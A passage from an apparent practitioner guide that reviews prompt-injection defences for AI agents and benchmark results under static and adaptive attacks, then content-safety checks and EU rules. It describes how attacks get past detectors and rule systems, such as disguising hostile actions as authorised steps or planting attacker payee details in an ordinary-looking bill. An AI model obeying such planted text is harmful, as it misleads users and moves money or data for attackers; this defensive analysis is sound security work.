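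Costa and colleagues say that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent that is no longer allowed to act after reading untrusted text. With GPT-4o, FIDES's task completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent with no defence. The second comparison is the relevant one for a team whose current assistant has no such restrictions.

When Shi and colleagues tested Progent with a simulated user who approved every request for wider permissions, only 1.0% of attacks succeeded. None succeeded with a careful human reviewer, though they assumed the reviewer had strong security awareness. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, which should reduce reviewer fatigue. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate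 ones.

### AgentDyn and tasks that need replanning

A design that fixes its plan in advance does well on AgentDojo partly because few of the tasks require a change of plan. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only 6 such tasks among the 97 in AgentDojo. Costa and colleagues use a broader category, tasks in which the right actions or answer depend on what the agent finds. By their count, it includes 5% of the office tasks but over 40% of the banking and messaging tasks.

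Li and colleagues published AgentDyn in February 2026 to test the harder cases. It has 60 open-ended tasks in shopping, software projects on GitHub and daily life, and 560 test cases with planted attacks. A task takes 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as in AgentDojo, and the agent has 33 tools instead of 20. Every task requires replanning and includes a helpful instruction from a third party. At a shop's checkout, for example, the site tells the agent that it has emailed a one-time password. The agent has to open the inbox, find the password and enter it, although the user never mentioned email.

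The researchers tested ten published defences. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result, and spotlighting marks untrusted text. ProtectAI, PIGuard and PromptGuard2 are injection detectors. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore instructions in data. DRIFT starts with a plan and rules but can revise them during the task. Each cell below gives utility without an attack, utility under attack and attack success rate, all in per cent.

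| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 / 55.5 / 37.8 | 51.7 / 57.0 / 20.6 | 60.0 / 55.4 / 11.9 | 10.0 / 6.2 / 11.9 |
| Sandwiching | 63.3 / 56.1 / 31.2 | 51.7 / 49.1 / 23.9 | 56.7 / 55.7 / 11.3 | 5.0 / 7.4 / 10.0 |
| Spotlighting | 55.0 / 52.2 / 27.6 | 58.3 / 52.6 / 16.9 | 58.3 / 57.1 / 3.8 | 10.0 / 6.8 / 14.9 |
| ProtectAI | 0.0 / 0.6 / 0.9 | 1.7 / 0.7 / 0.7 | 1.7 / 1.1 / 0.0 | 1.7 / 1.1 / 0.6 |
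| PIGuard | 10.0 / 1.5 / 1.7 | 11.7 / 2.2 / 1.8 | 11.7 / 2.9 / 1.3 | 3.3 / 0.0 / 0.7 |
| PromptGuard2 | 60.0 / 20.8 / 27.2 | 58.3 / 17.2 / 14.5 | 56.7 / 27.7 / 8.2 | 8.3 / 6.4 / 11.1 |
| Meta SecAlign | – | – | – | 55.0 / 53.4 / 9.0 |
| Tool filter | 8.3 / 4.9 / 4.2 | 1.7 / 0.9 / 0.0 | 1.7 / 0.5 / 0.0 | 5.0 / 4.7 / 2.5 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
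| Progent | 6.7 / 5.8 / 1.7 | 25.0 / 16.1 / 1.6 | 13.3 / 10.6 / 0.0 | 3.3 / 2.3 / 0.5 |
| DRIFT | 30.0 / 27.1 / 0.8 | 36.7 / 33.0 / 1.1 | 33.3 / 34.0 / 3.1 | 11.7 / 9.0 / 5.9 |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to its fixed program, which can't respond to an unexpected request for a password. The tool filter failed in a similar way because it removed tools that seemed unnecessary at the start. Progent can update its rules, but it struggled to choose the right tools from a large set. Its mistakes built up over long tasks until it blocked almost every useful tool.

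DRIFT kept the most utility among the designs that enforce rules outside the model. Li, Zhang and Xiao developed DRIFT and also worked on AgentDyn, so an independent test is valuable. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDyn on two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in *Evolution Under Fire*. CaMeL again completed no tasks. DRIFT completed 9 of 60 tasks on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 27 for the undefended agent, and none on Qwen, compared with 41.

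In their tests on Qwen, attacks succeeded in 510 of 560 cases with Progent and in only 180 without it. This is strange, because a system that can only block tool calls should not nearly triple the number of successful attacks. The scoring may explain it. Shi and colleagues found that one AgentDojo test counted a blocked call as a successful attack because the attempt still appeared in the log. Until somebody explains the result, it is weak evidence against Progent, but a good reason for a team to check how its own tests count blocked calls.

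Wang and colleagues also used an automated search to write and improve the software around the model. On GPT-4o-mini, their best version cut attack success from 50.4% to 3.0% and completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent, which suggests that defenses don't have to reduce utility. However, the search used AgentDyn itself as feedback, so the result may partly reflect fit to those 60 tasks.

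Li and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their main table uses older models because the standard attack was probably in the training data of newer ones. Without any defence, that attack succeeded 5.0% of the time on GPT-5.1 and 0.9% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An adaptive version raised those rates only to 5.6% and 3.0%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against recent models, so for those models AgentDyn is a better test of utility than of security. They also instructed every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so a deployment where a person can approve new steps might lose less utility.

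AgentDojo and AgentDyn are close to opposite extremes in how often the next step depends on something the assistant has to read first, and most deployments will fall between them. A team can estimate where its own deployment falls by sampling past requests and counting those with this dependency. If a fifth of requests had it, and a fixed-plan design completed none of those and 77% of the rest, the design would complete about 62% overall.

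### An adaptive test of Progent

Most evidence for these designs comes from static tests, which also made the defences broken by Nasr and colleagues look strong. Shi and colleagues did try three adaptive attacks on Progent, but attack success rose only marginally. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues also tested Progent against an adaptive attack, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both as the agent and to write Progent's rules. Their attack presented the hostile action as a harmless, already authorised step to try to get the rule-writing model to allow it.

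They ran everything three times. Each cell gives the mean attack success rate and then the utility under attack, in per cent.

| Setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 / 31.9 | 1.9 / 31.9 | 3.7 / 31.0 |
| Messaging | 58.3 / 47.5 | 10.8 / 20.8 | 4.2 / 19.2 |
| Office | 0.0 / 56.3 | 0.0 / 28.5 | 0.0 / 27.1 |
| Mean | 25.8 / 45.2 | 4.2 / 27.1 | 2.6 / 25.8 |

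The adaptive attack was less successful on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguise made the planted instruction less forceful, so the agent itself was less likely to follow it. The low figure may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. The office tasks can't show whether Progent improves security, because the small model ignored the planted text even without it. Progent halved utility on those tasks without preventing any attacks. It also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

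The researchers list further limits. They used only the first eight tasks in each setting and left out travel because the model got stuck in long loops. They tested one defence with one hand-written attack, and did not try an attack optimised with access to the model's internals or one that uses only permitted actions. The work has not been peer-reviewed, and the researchers' company, LaunchSafe, is building security tools on the same approach. They say the result is consistent with the idea that rules enforced outside the model are harder to beat, but does not prove it.

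### What these designs cannot stop

A labelling design depends on accurate initial labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so FIDES had complete information about where attacks could appear, which no real team has. In the housing association's database, labelling everything in the tenancy records as trusted would include the notes that officers paste from tenants' emails. Narisetty and colleagues warn that FIDES in its deployed form treats data with a missing label as trusted, so a forgotten label leaves untrusted data unprotected without anyone noticing.

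Information can also leak without any forbidden transfer. Suppose an assistant books an inspection through an outside contractor only if a tenant's record mentions a medical condition. The contractor never receives the record but can infer the condition from the booking. FIDES tracks direct copying of data and doesn't prevent this kind of inference. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, CaMeL, one of which used an error that the attacker deliberately triggered. Blocking every action that depends on private data would prevent these leaks, but the assistant would be able to do very little.

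An attacker can also work within the permitted actions. If a user asks an agent to book a hotel, planted text might steer it to a different hotel that the rules also allow. Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks of this kind from their AgentDojo tests. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel's listing could falsify it, which would fool a human too. That is a fair reason not to require Progent to prevent these attacks, but they can still make the agent book the wrong hotel.

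The largest gap is planted text that makes an answer false without triggering any forbidden action. For example, an email could cause the reading model to leave out a complaint, and the summary would still look normal. Debenedetti and colleagues exclude such attacks from what CaMeL is meant to stop, and Shi and colleagues exclude them for Progent. Costa and colleagues removed them from their count of successful attacks on FIDES, so their result of zero successful attacks doesn't cover them. They note that a policy could require a message's content, as well as its recipient, to be trusted. For the housing association, that policy would block every summary of a tenant's email.

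Rules on tool calls help a great deal when an assistant can move money. They have no actions to block in a system that only answers questions from documents, such as GOV.UK Chat, where the main thing an attacker could achieve is a false answer.

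## Making the model less likely to obey planted instructions

To keep planted text from changing an answer, a team can mark untrusted text in the prompt, use a model trained to ignore instructions in data, or scan the text and remove suspicious parts before the model reads it. A retrieval system can also discard every sentence that has little to do with the question. These methods lower the chance that an attack succeeds, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the attacker and the number of attempts.

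### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting puts markers around each passage or tool result, and the system prompt tells the model never to follow instructions between the markers. Some versions also alter the untrusted text itself to show where it came from. Sandwiching repeats the officer's question about repair deadlines after the tenant's email, so the model reads the question last instead of an order at the end of the email.

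Both methods need only a change to the prompt template and a few extra tokens, and they usually have little effect on how many tasks the model completes. Nasr and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo tasks with no defence, 75% with spotlighting and 73% with sandwiching. With Llama 3.3 70B, however, spotlighting cut the figure from 57% to 39%, so a team should check the effect on its own model.

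Sandwiching seems to work better than spotlighting. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of fixed attack on a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B. On average, 33% of the attacks succeeded with no defence, 29% with spotlighting and 17% with sandwiching. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) tested question answering from retrieved text, which is closer to the housing assistant's work. With Llama 3.1 70B, fixed attacks succeeded 70% of the time with no defence, 57% with spotlighting and 29% with sandwiching.

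Despite those averages, one attack that imitates a conversation drifting gradually to a new topic succeeded 97% of the time against spotlighting and 80% against sandwiching. A plain warning placed before the data also became less effective as texts got longer. It allowed 43% of attacks with short texts and 81% with texts of about 4,000 words, while sandwiching held steady.

### Training the model to prefer the user's instruction

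StruQ and SecAlign are related methods that change the model instead of the prompt. StruQ reserves special tokens to separate the instruction from the data, then trains the model on examples that contain planted instructions, where the correct response answers only the user's instruction. SecAlign uses two responses to the same input containing a planted instruction, one that follows the user and one that follows the attacker, and trains the model to make the first more likely and the second less likely. Meta SecAlign is a released model from the same research.

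Training adds no extra step when the model answers a question, and it doesn't have to make the model less useful. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, Meta SecAlign completed 73% of AgentDojo tasks, more than the Llama model it was built from. But this training requires access to the model's weights, so organizations that use a closed model have to rely on the vendor's training.

According to He and colleagues, StruQ and SecAlign learn to recognise a handful of hand-written attack templates, so a reworded attack can get past them. To address this, they had another model invent new attacks for the training data, but it settled on two templates that worked and kept repeating them. The extra training made the defended model slightly more vulnerable to a family of attacks it hadn't seen, raising their success rate from 26% to 31%.

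Their own method, RETA, published in June 2026, tries to fix this in two stages:

1. **Collecting varied attacks.** An attacking model writes injections against a frozen copy of the model that needs protection. It earns a reward when an injection works and another when the injection uses an unfamiliar strategy. To measure unfamiliarity, the software keeps a dictionary of known strategies, and a judge model scores from 1 to 5 how well they explain the new injection. A score of 1 earns the full variety reward and a score of 5 earns none.
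2. **Training the defended model.** Before each tool call, the model writes down its reasoning. It has to point out anything in the latest tool result that tries to divert it, and check that its next action follows from the user's request alone. It earns rewards for not carrying out the attacker's task, for completing the user's task and for reasoning that makes both checks.

Suppose an officer asks for the repair deadline in Ms Ahmed's case, and her email contains an instruction to look up a neighbour. A model trained with RETA should detect that the instruction isn't part of the officer's request, ignore it and look up the deadline. Because the model compares its next step with the officer's request, which the attacker can't edit, it doesn't need to recognise the wording of the attack.

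Each stage appears to help. The strongest automated attack that He and colleagues used succeeded in 20 of 40 cases against a version trained only on fixed attacks, in seven against a version trained on the varied attacks, and in three against the complete method. In some of the remaining failures, the model correctly wrote that an instruction was untrusted but still carried it out. In others, it was too cautious to use information that the user's task required, such as a payment detail from a tool result. The written reasoning also adds tokens and delay to every request.

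### Scanning text with an injection detector

An injection detector scores each piece of text, and the software blocks the text or raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard, which came from academic researchers, are small classifiers trained on harmless text and known attacks. Google sells a similar check, Model Armor, as a cloud service, but its workings are not public. A team can put any of these in front of an existing assistant without changing the model.

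Detectors can make an assistant much less useful. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of tasks without a detector, 72% with Prompt Guard, 59% with Model Armor and 39% with PIGuard. PIGuard caused the largest drop, although its developers designed it to reduce false alarms. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that PIGuard cut the share of tasks completed by between a quarter and a half, because it removed harmless content that the assistant needed. In AgentDyn's more open-ended tasks, detectors also blocked helpful instructions that the agent was supposed to follow.

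By contrast, He and colleagues saw no loss on clean tasks when they added PIGuard to Qwen3-4B, which completed 64% of them with the detector and 62% without it. Differences in set-up may explain part of the disagreement. Ma and colleagues, for example, scored every sentence separately and deleted the ones PIGuard flagged, which gives the detector many chances to remove something useful. A buyer therefore needs to know what text the detector will score and what happens to flagged text.

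### Five attacks in 50,000 passages

Even a detector with an apparently low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 5 of the housing assistant's 50,000 passages a day contain a planted instruction, and the association buys a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages. On an average day it produces

$$5 \times 0.95 = 4.75 \text{ true alarms and } 49{,}995 \times 0.01 \approx 500 \text{ false alarms.}$$

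Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If each alarm takes three minutes to check, the day's alarms take 25 hours of staff time.

To find a tolerable false positive rate, let $p$ be the share of passages that contain an attack, $r$ the share of attacks that the detector catches and $f$ the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

$$q = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = \frac{rp}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

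For half of the alarms to be real ($q = 0.5$), $f$ can be no higher than about 0.0095%, or one false alarm per 10,500 harmless passages. The detector in the example would need to raise false alarms about 100 times less often. If the association accepts that only one alarm in ten is real, $f$ can rise to 0.086%, or 43 false alarms a day.

The software could also remove flagged passages automatically. Nobody would then have to check the alarms, but false alarms would remove harmless passages that may be needed to answer a question. If the software flags each harmless passage independently with probability $f$, a question with five such passages has a probability of $1-(1-f)^5$ of having at least one removed.

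| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Time to check all alarms | Questions a day that lose a harmless passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 0.9% | 25 hours | 490 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 9% | 2 hours 45 minutes | 50 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 49% | 30 minutes | 5 |

For this association, a false alarm rate of 0.1% might be acceptable with automatic removal, since it would affect one question in 200 and the other four passages may well contain the answer. If staff checked each alarm by hand, the rate would need to be close to 0.01%. Alarms will also repeat, because the same page of the repairs manual may come up hundreds of times a day. Once staff have cleared a passage, the software can skip that exact text, but it must scan the passage again after any edit.

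A vendor can't demonstrate such a low rate on a small test set. If a detector's true false positive rate is $f$, the chance that it flags none of $n$ harmless passages is $(1-f)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a test needs about $3/0.0001 = 30{,}000$ harmless passages with no false alarms. The association reads more than that in a day, so it could run the detector on its own traffic before letting it block anything.

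The example favors the detector by assuming that the 95% detection rate holds for every attack. An attacker who can try different wordings will look for ones the detector misses.

### Keeping relevant text instead of searching for attacks

MINE, which Phan and colleagues developed at Qualcomm, splits the retrieved text into short pieces of at least 50 characters and keeps those that are relevant to the question and similar to one another. It does not try to recognise attacks. For example, an instruction to write a shoe advertisement has little to do with a question about a historic building, so MINE drops it along with other irrelevant text.

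The selection uses the same kind of vectors as the search step. For any set of pieces, let $s$ be the similarity between the question's vector and the average vector of the set, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Let $V$ be the average squared distance between the pieces and that average. MINE looks for a set with a high value of

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-s^2) - 0.4\,V.$$

The first term rewards relevance: it equals 0.51 when $s$ is 0.8 and 0.02 when $s$ is 0.2. The second term penalises a set that contains an outlier. Since $n$ pieces form $2^n$ possible sets, the software can't try them all. Instead, it gives each piece a weight, adjusts all the weights together in 20 small steps and keeps the five highest-weighted pieces from a short text or the top 40 from a long one. It then puts the most relevant piece first.

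On short texts with Llama 3.1 70B, fixed attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time with MINE, and the model answered 92% of questions correctly. When the defense just kept the five pieces most similar to the question, 7.6% of attacks succeeded and 84% of answers were correct, so the penalty for outliers improves both security and accuracy. With no attack present, MINE lowered accuracy only from 92.5% to 92.2%. It also shortened the prompt, which made answers from long documents faster than with sandwiching.

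These results are from questions with a short factual answer somewhere in the text. MINE may work less well for a request such as "summarise this email", where the whole email is relevant. Phan and colleagues warn that their way of splitting text can fail on code and tables, which would matter for a rent schedule. A more serious problem is that MINE protects against text that changes the model's task but not against text that gives false information about the subject. A web page that states a false repair deadline is highly relevant to a question about repair deadlines, so MINE would probably put it near the top.

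### The Attacker Moves Second

Nasr and colleagues published their adaptive tests of twelve defences in October 2025. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One of the lead researchers, Chawin Sitawarin, had helped develop StruQ, one of the defences tested.

The defences covered four approaches. Spotlighting, sandwiching and RPO change the prompt. StruQ, Meta SecAlign and Circuit Breakers train the model. Prompt Guard, PIGuard, Model Armor and a detector from the company Protect AI scan text. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret word while it reads the data, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the data probably caused it.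 RPO and Circuit Breakers target jailbreaks, and the other ten target prompt injection.

All four kinds of attack follow the same loop: propose a text, score the result, keep the best attempts and revise them.

- **Gradient attacks** use the model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change. The researchers found these unreliable and used them only on RPO, where 96% succeeded.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model on its own successes and failures. It beat RPO 98% of the time, and Circuit Breakers and StruQ every time. It also bypassed Data Sentinel in every case.
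- **Search** asks a language model to improve earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries for each test case. The researchers used it on the eight defences they tested in AgentDojo.
- **Human attackers** took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They beat every challenge.

The headline result is that attack success rates against spotlighting and sandwiching rose from as low as 1% in static tests to above 95%. The detailed figures are less clear-cut. Each cell below gives the percentage success rate of AgentDojo's standard fixed attack, followed by that of the search attack. The last column instead gives the percentage of tasks Gemini completed with no attack.

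| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign 70B | Utility, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30 / 100 | 0 / 75 | 35 / 100 | 5 / 96 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 / 99 | 0 / 47 | 28 / 99 | 1 / 99 | 75 |
| Sandwiching | 21 / 95 | 0 / 69 | 25 / 100 | 4 / 99 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 / 90 | 0 / 81 | 31 / 94 | 6 / 94 | 39 |
| PIGuard | 0 / 71 | 0 / 49 | 1 / 61 | 0 / 64 | 39 |
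| Prompt Guard | 26 / 94 | 0 / 75 | 35 / 99 | 4 / 95 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 / 90 | 0 / 56 | 33 / 82 | 4 / 82 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 23 / 95 | 0 / 84 | 58 |

The 1% figure comes from testing spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, a model on which only 5% of the fixed attacks succeeded even without it. On Gemini, spotlighting barely affected even the fixed attack, which succeeded 28% of the time. On GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded 47% of the time against spotlighting, well short of 95%.

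The table helps explain why static figures mislead. Some measure the model more than the defence. GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack with no defence at all, so any defence added to it would have scored a perfect 0%. Other figures are low because developers often train or tune a defence on public attacks and then test it on attacks of the same kind. PIGuard blocked almost all the fixed attacks, which address the assistant openly, but let through text that presented the attacker's task as routine office procedure. A static test also gives each attack only one attempt, while the search attack needed a median of 14 queries to beat spotlighting on Gemini.

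Many of the original papers did include attacks optimised by computer. According to Nasr and colleagues, these were usually general-purpose attacks with a small budget, not adapted to the defence under test.

The attackers in this study had advantages that an outsider may lack. The search attack received each detector's confidence score, and human participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Somebody who emails the housing association sees neither, but if the association uses a product that anyone can buy, an attacker can practise on their own copy. A success rate of 90% here means that the search found a working attack in 90% of the test cases, not that 90% of hostile emails would work.

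The automated tests also covered only 80 cases from three of AgentDojo's four settings. The researchers left out designs such as CaMeL, which plan before they read untrusted text, because the attack could not have worked against them in most of these cases. They still regard detectors as a lightweight way to stop unsophisticated attacks, and as a limited part of a wider defence.

### Later defences under adaptive attack

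Newer defences have lower figures, but their testers used very different attackers.

| Defence | Who ran the adaptive test | What the attacker had | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETA | Its developers | Six automated methods and 40 cases per model | 2.92% on Qwen3-4B and 3.75% on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the six methods |
| PIGuard | The AutoDojo team, including two of PIGuard's developers | Six rounds of revision, with no information about the defence | 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash |
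| MINE | Its developers | Full knowledge of the method, but one fixed attack design | 4.76% on short texts and 23.20% on long ones |

Six attack methods, each tried on 40 cases, succeeded against RETA in seven of 240 attempts, an average of 2.92%. On the same model, the average was 12.5% for Meta SecAlign and 32.1% with no defence. However, an attacker can choose the best method, which beat RETA in three of the 40 cases, or 7.5%. An attacker who tried all six would have succeeded in three to seven cases (7.5% to 17.5%), depending on how often the methods succeeded on the same cases.

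The attacks used by He and colleagues may also have been weak. Although they chose cases in which a simple fixed attack had already succeeded against the undefended model, their strongest method beat undefended Qwen3-4B only 57.5% of the time. The search attack of Nasr and colleagues beat undefended Gemini and Llama in every case. Against Meta SecAlign, the success rate was 25% in the study by He and colleagues and 96% in the study by Nasr and colleagues, although the underlying models differed.

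The 200-query limit in that strongest method probably doesn't explain the gap, because the earlier search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. The gap might instead come from a less capable attacking model, or from a small target model that fails at the attacker's task as often as at the user's. RETA looks like an improvement over Meta SecAlign under equal conditions, but nobody outside the team has yet shown that it withstands a stronger attacker. Under adaptive attack, however, Qwen3-4B completed only 56% of the users' tasks with RETA, compared with 69% with Meta SecAlign.

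AutoDojo gives its attacker much less help than Nasr and colleagues did. The attacker plants a text, sees only how many times it worked across different user requests, and asks a strong language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to work out why and write a better version. After six rounds, AutoDojo keeps the best new text. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked every static attack but let through 28.0% of AutoDojo's. The same attacker succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, so PIGuard still stopped about half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

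The attacker's success rate rose only slightly with more rounds, from 26.0% after two to 30.8% after twelve. It fell to 23.4% when Ma and colleagues showed the attacking model PIGuard's scores, because the model then wrote texts that passed the detector but no longer got the assistant to obey.

In one of their cases, a user asks a banking assistant to pay a bill stored in a file. In the static attack, the file contains a message addressed to the assistant, and the PIGuard detector removes it. In the revised attack, the file looks like an ordinary bill, but the payment details are the attacker's. PIGuard lets it through because no sentence reads as an order to an AI system, and the assistant pays. The same trick works on accounts departments, and in both cases the remedy is to take the payee's details from a trusted record instead of the bill.

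Attacks also succeed more often when the user's request leaves the task open. With the PIGuard detector protecting GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user specified the whole task, and in 54.2% of cases where the assistant had to find out from a document what to do, for example when asked to work through an online to-do list. There were only 24 cases of the second kind, but the pattern also appeared with other detectors and with no defence. Housing officers could reduce the risk by asking the assistant to "draft a reply that gives the repair deadline" instead of "deal with this email".

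Ma and colleagues also attacked some of the designs that restrict actions outside the model. Their attacker succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent on GPT-4o-mini and 6.4% against DRIFT, both far below its success rate against PIGuard. CaMeL protected best overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced utility the most. These results support such designs against an adaptive attacker, though one with fairly few resources.

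Phan and colleagues tested MINE by hiding the attacker's order inside text on the same topic as the document and planting it at both ends. MINE performed well on short texts. On long ones, where it keeps 40 pieces instead of five, nearly a quarter of attacks succeeded and accuracy fell to 65%. With sandwiching, 40% of the same attacks on long texts succeeded. If anything, the comparison favours sandwiching, because the researchers wrote part of the attack specifically to get past MINE. They did not revise the attack after each failure, so a persistent attacker might do better against either defence.

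### Reading a developer's own figures

Model developers publish the results of prompt injection tests on their own models in system cards, the documents that accompany a release. These results matter to a team that rents a closed model, because the team can't retrain the model and may not be able to test it as thoroughly as the developer can. But the developer chooses the attacks, the tasks and the number of attempts, and may have tested the model with extra safeguards that a customer who connects to it directly doesn't get.

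An attack that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can still be likely to succeed over many. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, 0.9% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting at one of the model's settings. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from failures and can reuse a text that works. If a system card gives only a single-attempt rate, the housing association should not treat it as the chance of a successful attack in a month.

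The association can still use such figures to choose between models if the developers ran the same attacks with the same number of attempts. It can then add sandwiching, which costs almost nothing, and try MINE on questions about policy. These steps may keep false policy advice at the low rate the association has decided to tolerate, but they are not enough for outcomes it has ruled out entirely, such as the leak of a protected address.

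## Setting up content-safety checks

A content check examines text for things it should not contain. It can stop a draft that reveals a neighbour's arrears, whether the cause was a planted instruction, a permissions error or an ordinary mistake by the model. To set one up, a team writes down what content it forbids, decides which texts to check and with what kind of software, chooses the threshold at which a text fails, and decides what happens to texts that fail.

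### Writing the policy

A content policy lists what the system must not produce. One-word categories such as "violence" are too vague, because the housing association's officers deal with violent incidents and need to read about them. Each rule should come with at least one example that is only just allowed and one that is only just forbidden.

| Category | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | A summary that quotes a neighbour's threat against a tenant | A draft that threatens the tenant |
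| Self-harm | A summary that tells the officer a tenant has written about suicide | A draft that discourages the tenant from seeking help |
| Discrimination | A quotation from a racist complaint that the officer has to investigate | Advice to offer a flat only to applicants of one nationality |
| Eviction | The notice period for rent arrears | A suggestion to change the locks while the tenant is out |
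| Confidential data | A tenant's rent balance in a draft to that tenant | Her neighbour's balance in the same draft |

Examples of allowed content matter as much as examples of forbidden content, because a check that blocked every mention of suicide would prevent an officer from seeing an emergency and responding to it.

To find borderline cases, the team can take real emails and answers, ask two housing officers to label them separately, and rewrite any rule they apply differently. If two officers can't apply a rule consistently, software is unlikely to do better. The team should also set some labelled cases aside to test the check.

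### Legal bans on content

The policy has to cover anything the law forbids. Two new European Union bans on AI-generated content apply from 2 December 2026, so they are not yet binding in early October. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), one covers systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person without explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material as defined in a 2011 directive, which already requires member states to criminalise it.

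The bans are narrow for deployers, the organisations that use a system. According to the recitals (explanatory notes) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a deployer breaks the bans only if it uses a system in order to make such material, which includes getting round the system's safeguards, and not if it generates the material by accident.

A provider, which places a system on the market or puts it into service, has a heavier duty. If people could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with the system, the provider needs adequate safeguards, and the recitals give content filters as an example. A company that builds an image tool on somebody else's model and releases it under its own name can be a provider, in which case the heavier duty applies. Providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December to meet the duty to mark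 generated content as artificial, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the campaign group EDRi, says that legislators rushed the bans through the wrong process and still allow companies to export systems that are illegal inside the EU. The bans will change very little for the housing assistant, which produces only text. Data protection law is much more relevant, and it already applies to every answer that contains a tenant's details.

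### Where to check

A check on the user's message can stop a forbidden request early. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API with long-context inputs and streaming outputs* (2024) notes that a RAG system can run this check before retrieval, which saves the cost of searching and generating. The message is also easier to judge than an unfinished answer because, as *Predict, Don't React* (2026) points out, the whole text is available. However, checking the message doesn't catch harmful answers to harmless questions.

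For the association, checking retrieved passages for confidentiality labels makes more sense than checking them for harmful language, since officers need to read angry and distressing emails. A separate label check might have caught the labelled emails that Copilot Chat summarised because of a coding error. A system that searches public comments could check each comment for abuse once, when adding it to the index, instead of at every retrieval.

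The answer is the most important thing to check because the user will read it. The association could therefore use a light check on messages, a label check on passages and a full check on answers.

### Four kinds of check

**Pattern rules** match an exact string or a fixed format, such as the two letters, six digits and final letter of a British National Insurance number. They run almost instantly, cost almost nothing and always give the same result for the same text, but they don't take meaning into account. A list of racist words would block a racist remark quoted in a complaint but miss a politely worded suggestion to discriminate.

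**Trained content classifiers** learn from labelled examples. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian are families of language models trained as classifiers. The software sends the classifier a message or an answer and gets back a verdict, often with a category. A team can run these models on its own machines, so tenants' data stays there, and the smaller ones are fast enough to check every answer. Their main weakness is that the developer chose the categories. These usually include hate and self-harm but are unlikely to include unlawful eviction, so the association might have to collect examples and train the classifier further.

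**Models that read a written policy** avoid this retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models, which anyone can download. The association could give either model its table of allowed and forbidden examples, and change a rule by editing the text. The model reasons about the policy before giving a verdict, which makes it slower and more expensive. TechInformed reports that the smaller model fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, but that computing cost and delay may make it impractical to check everything.

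According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks than its more flexible gpt-oss-safeguard models. The models' written reasoning can help a reviewer see why they flagged something, but OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) lists "hallucinated chains of thought" among the problems observed, so the reviewer should also check the answer against the policy.

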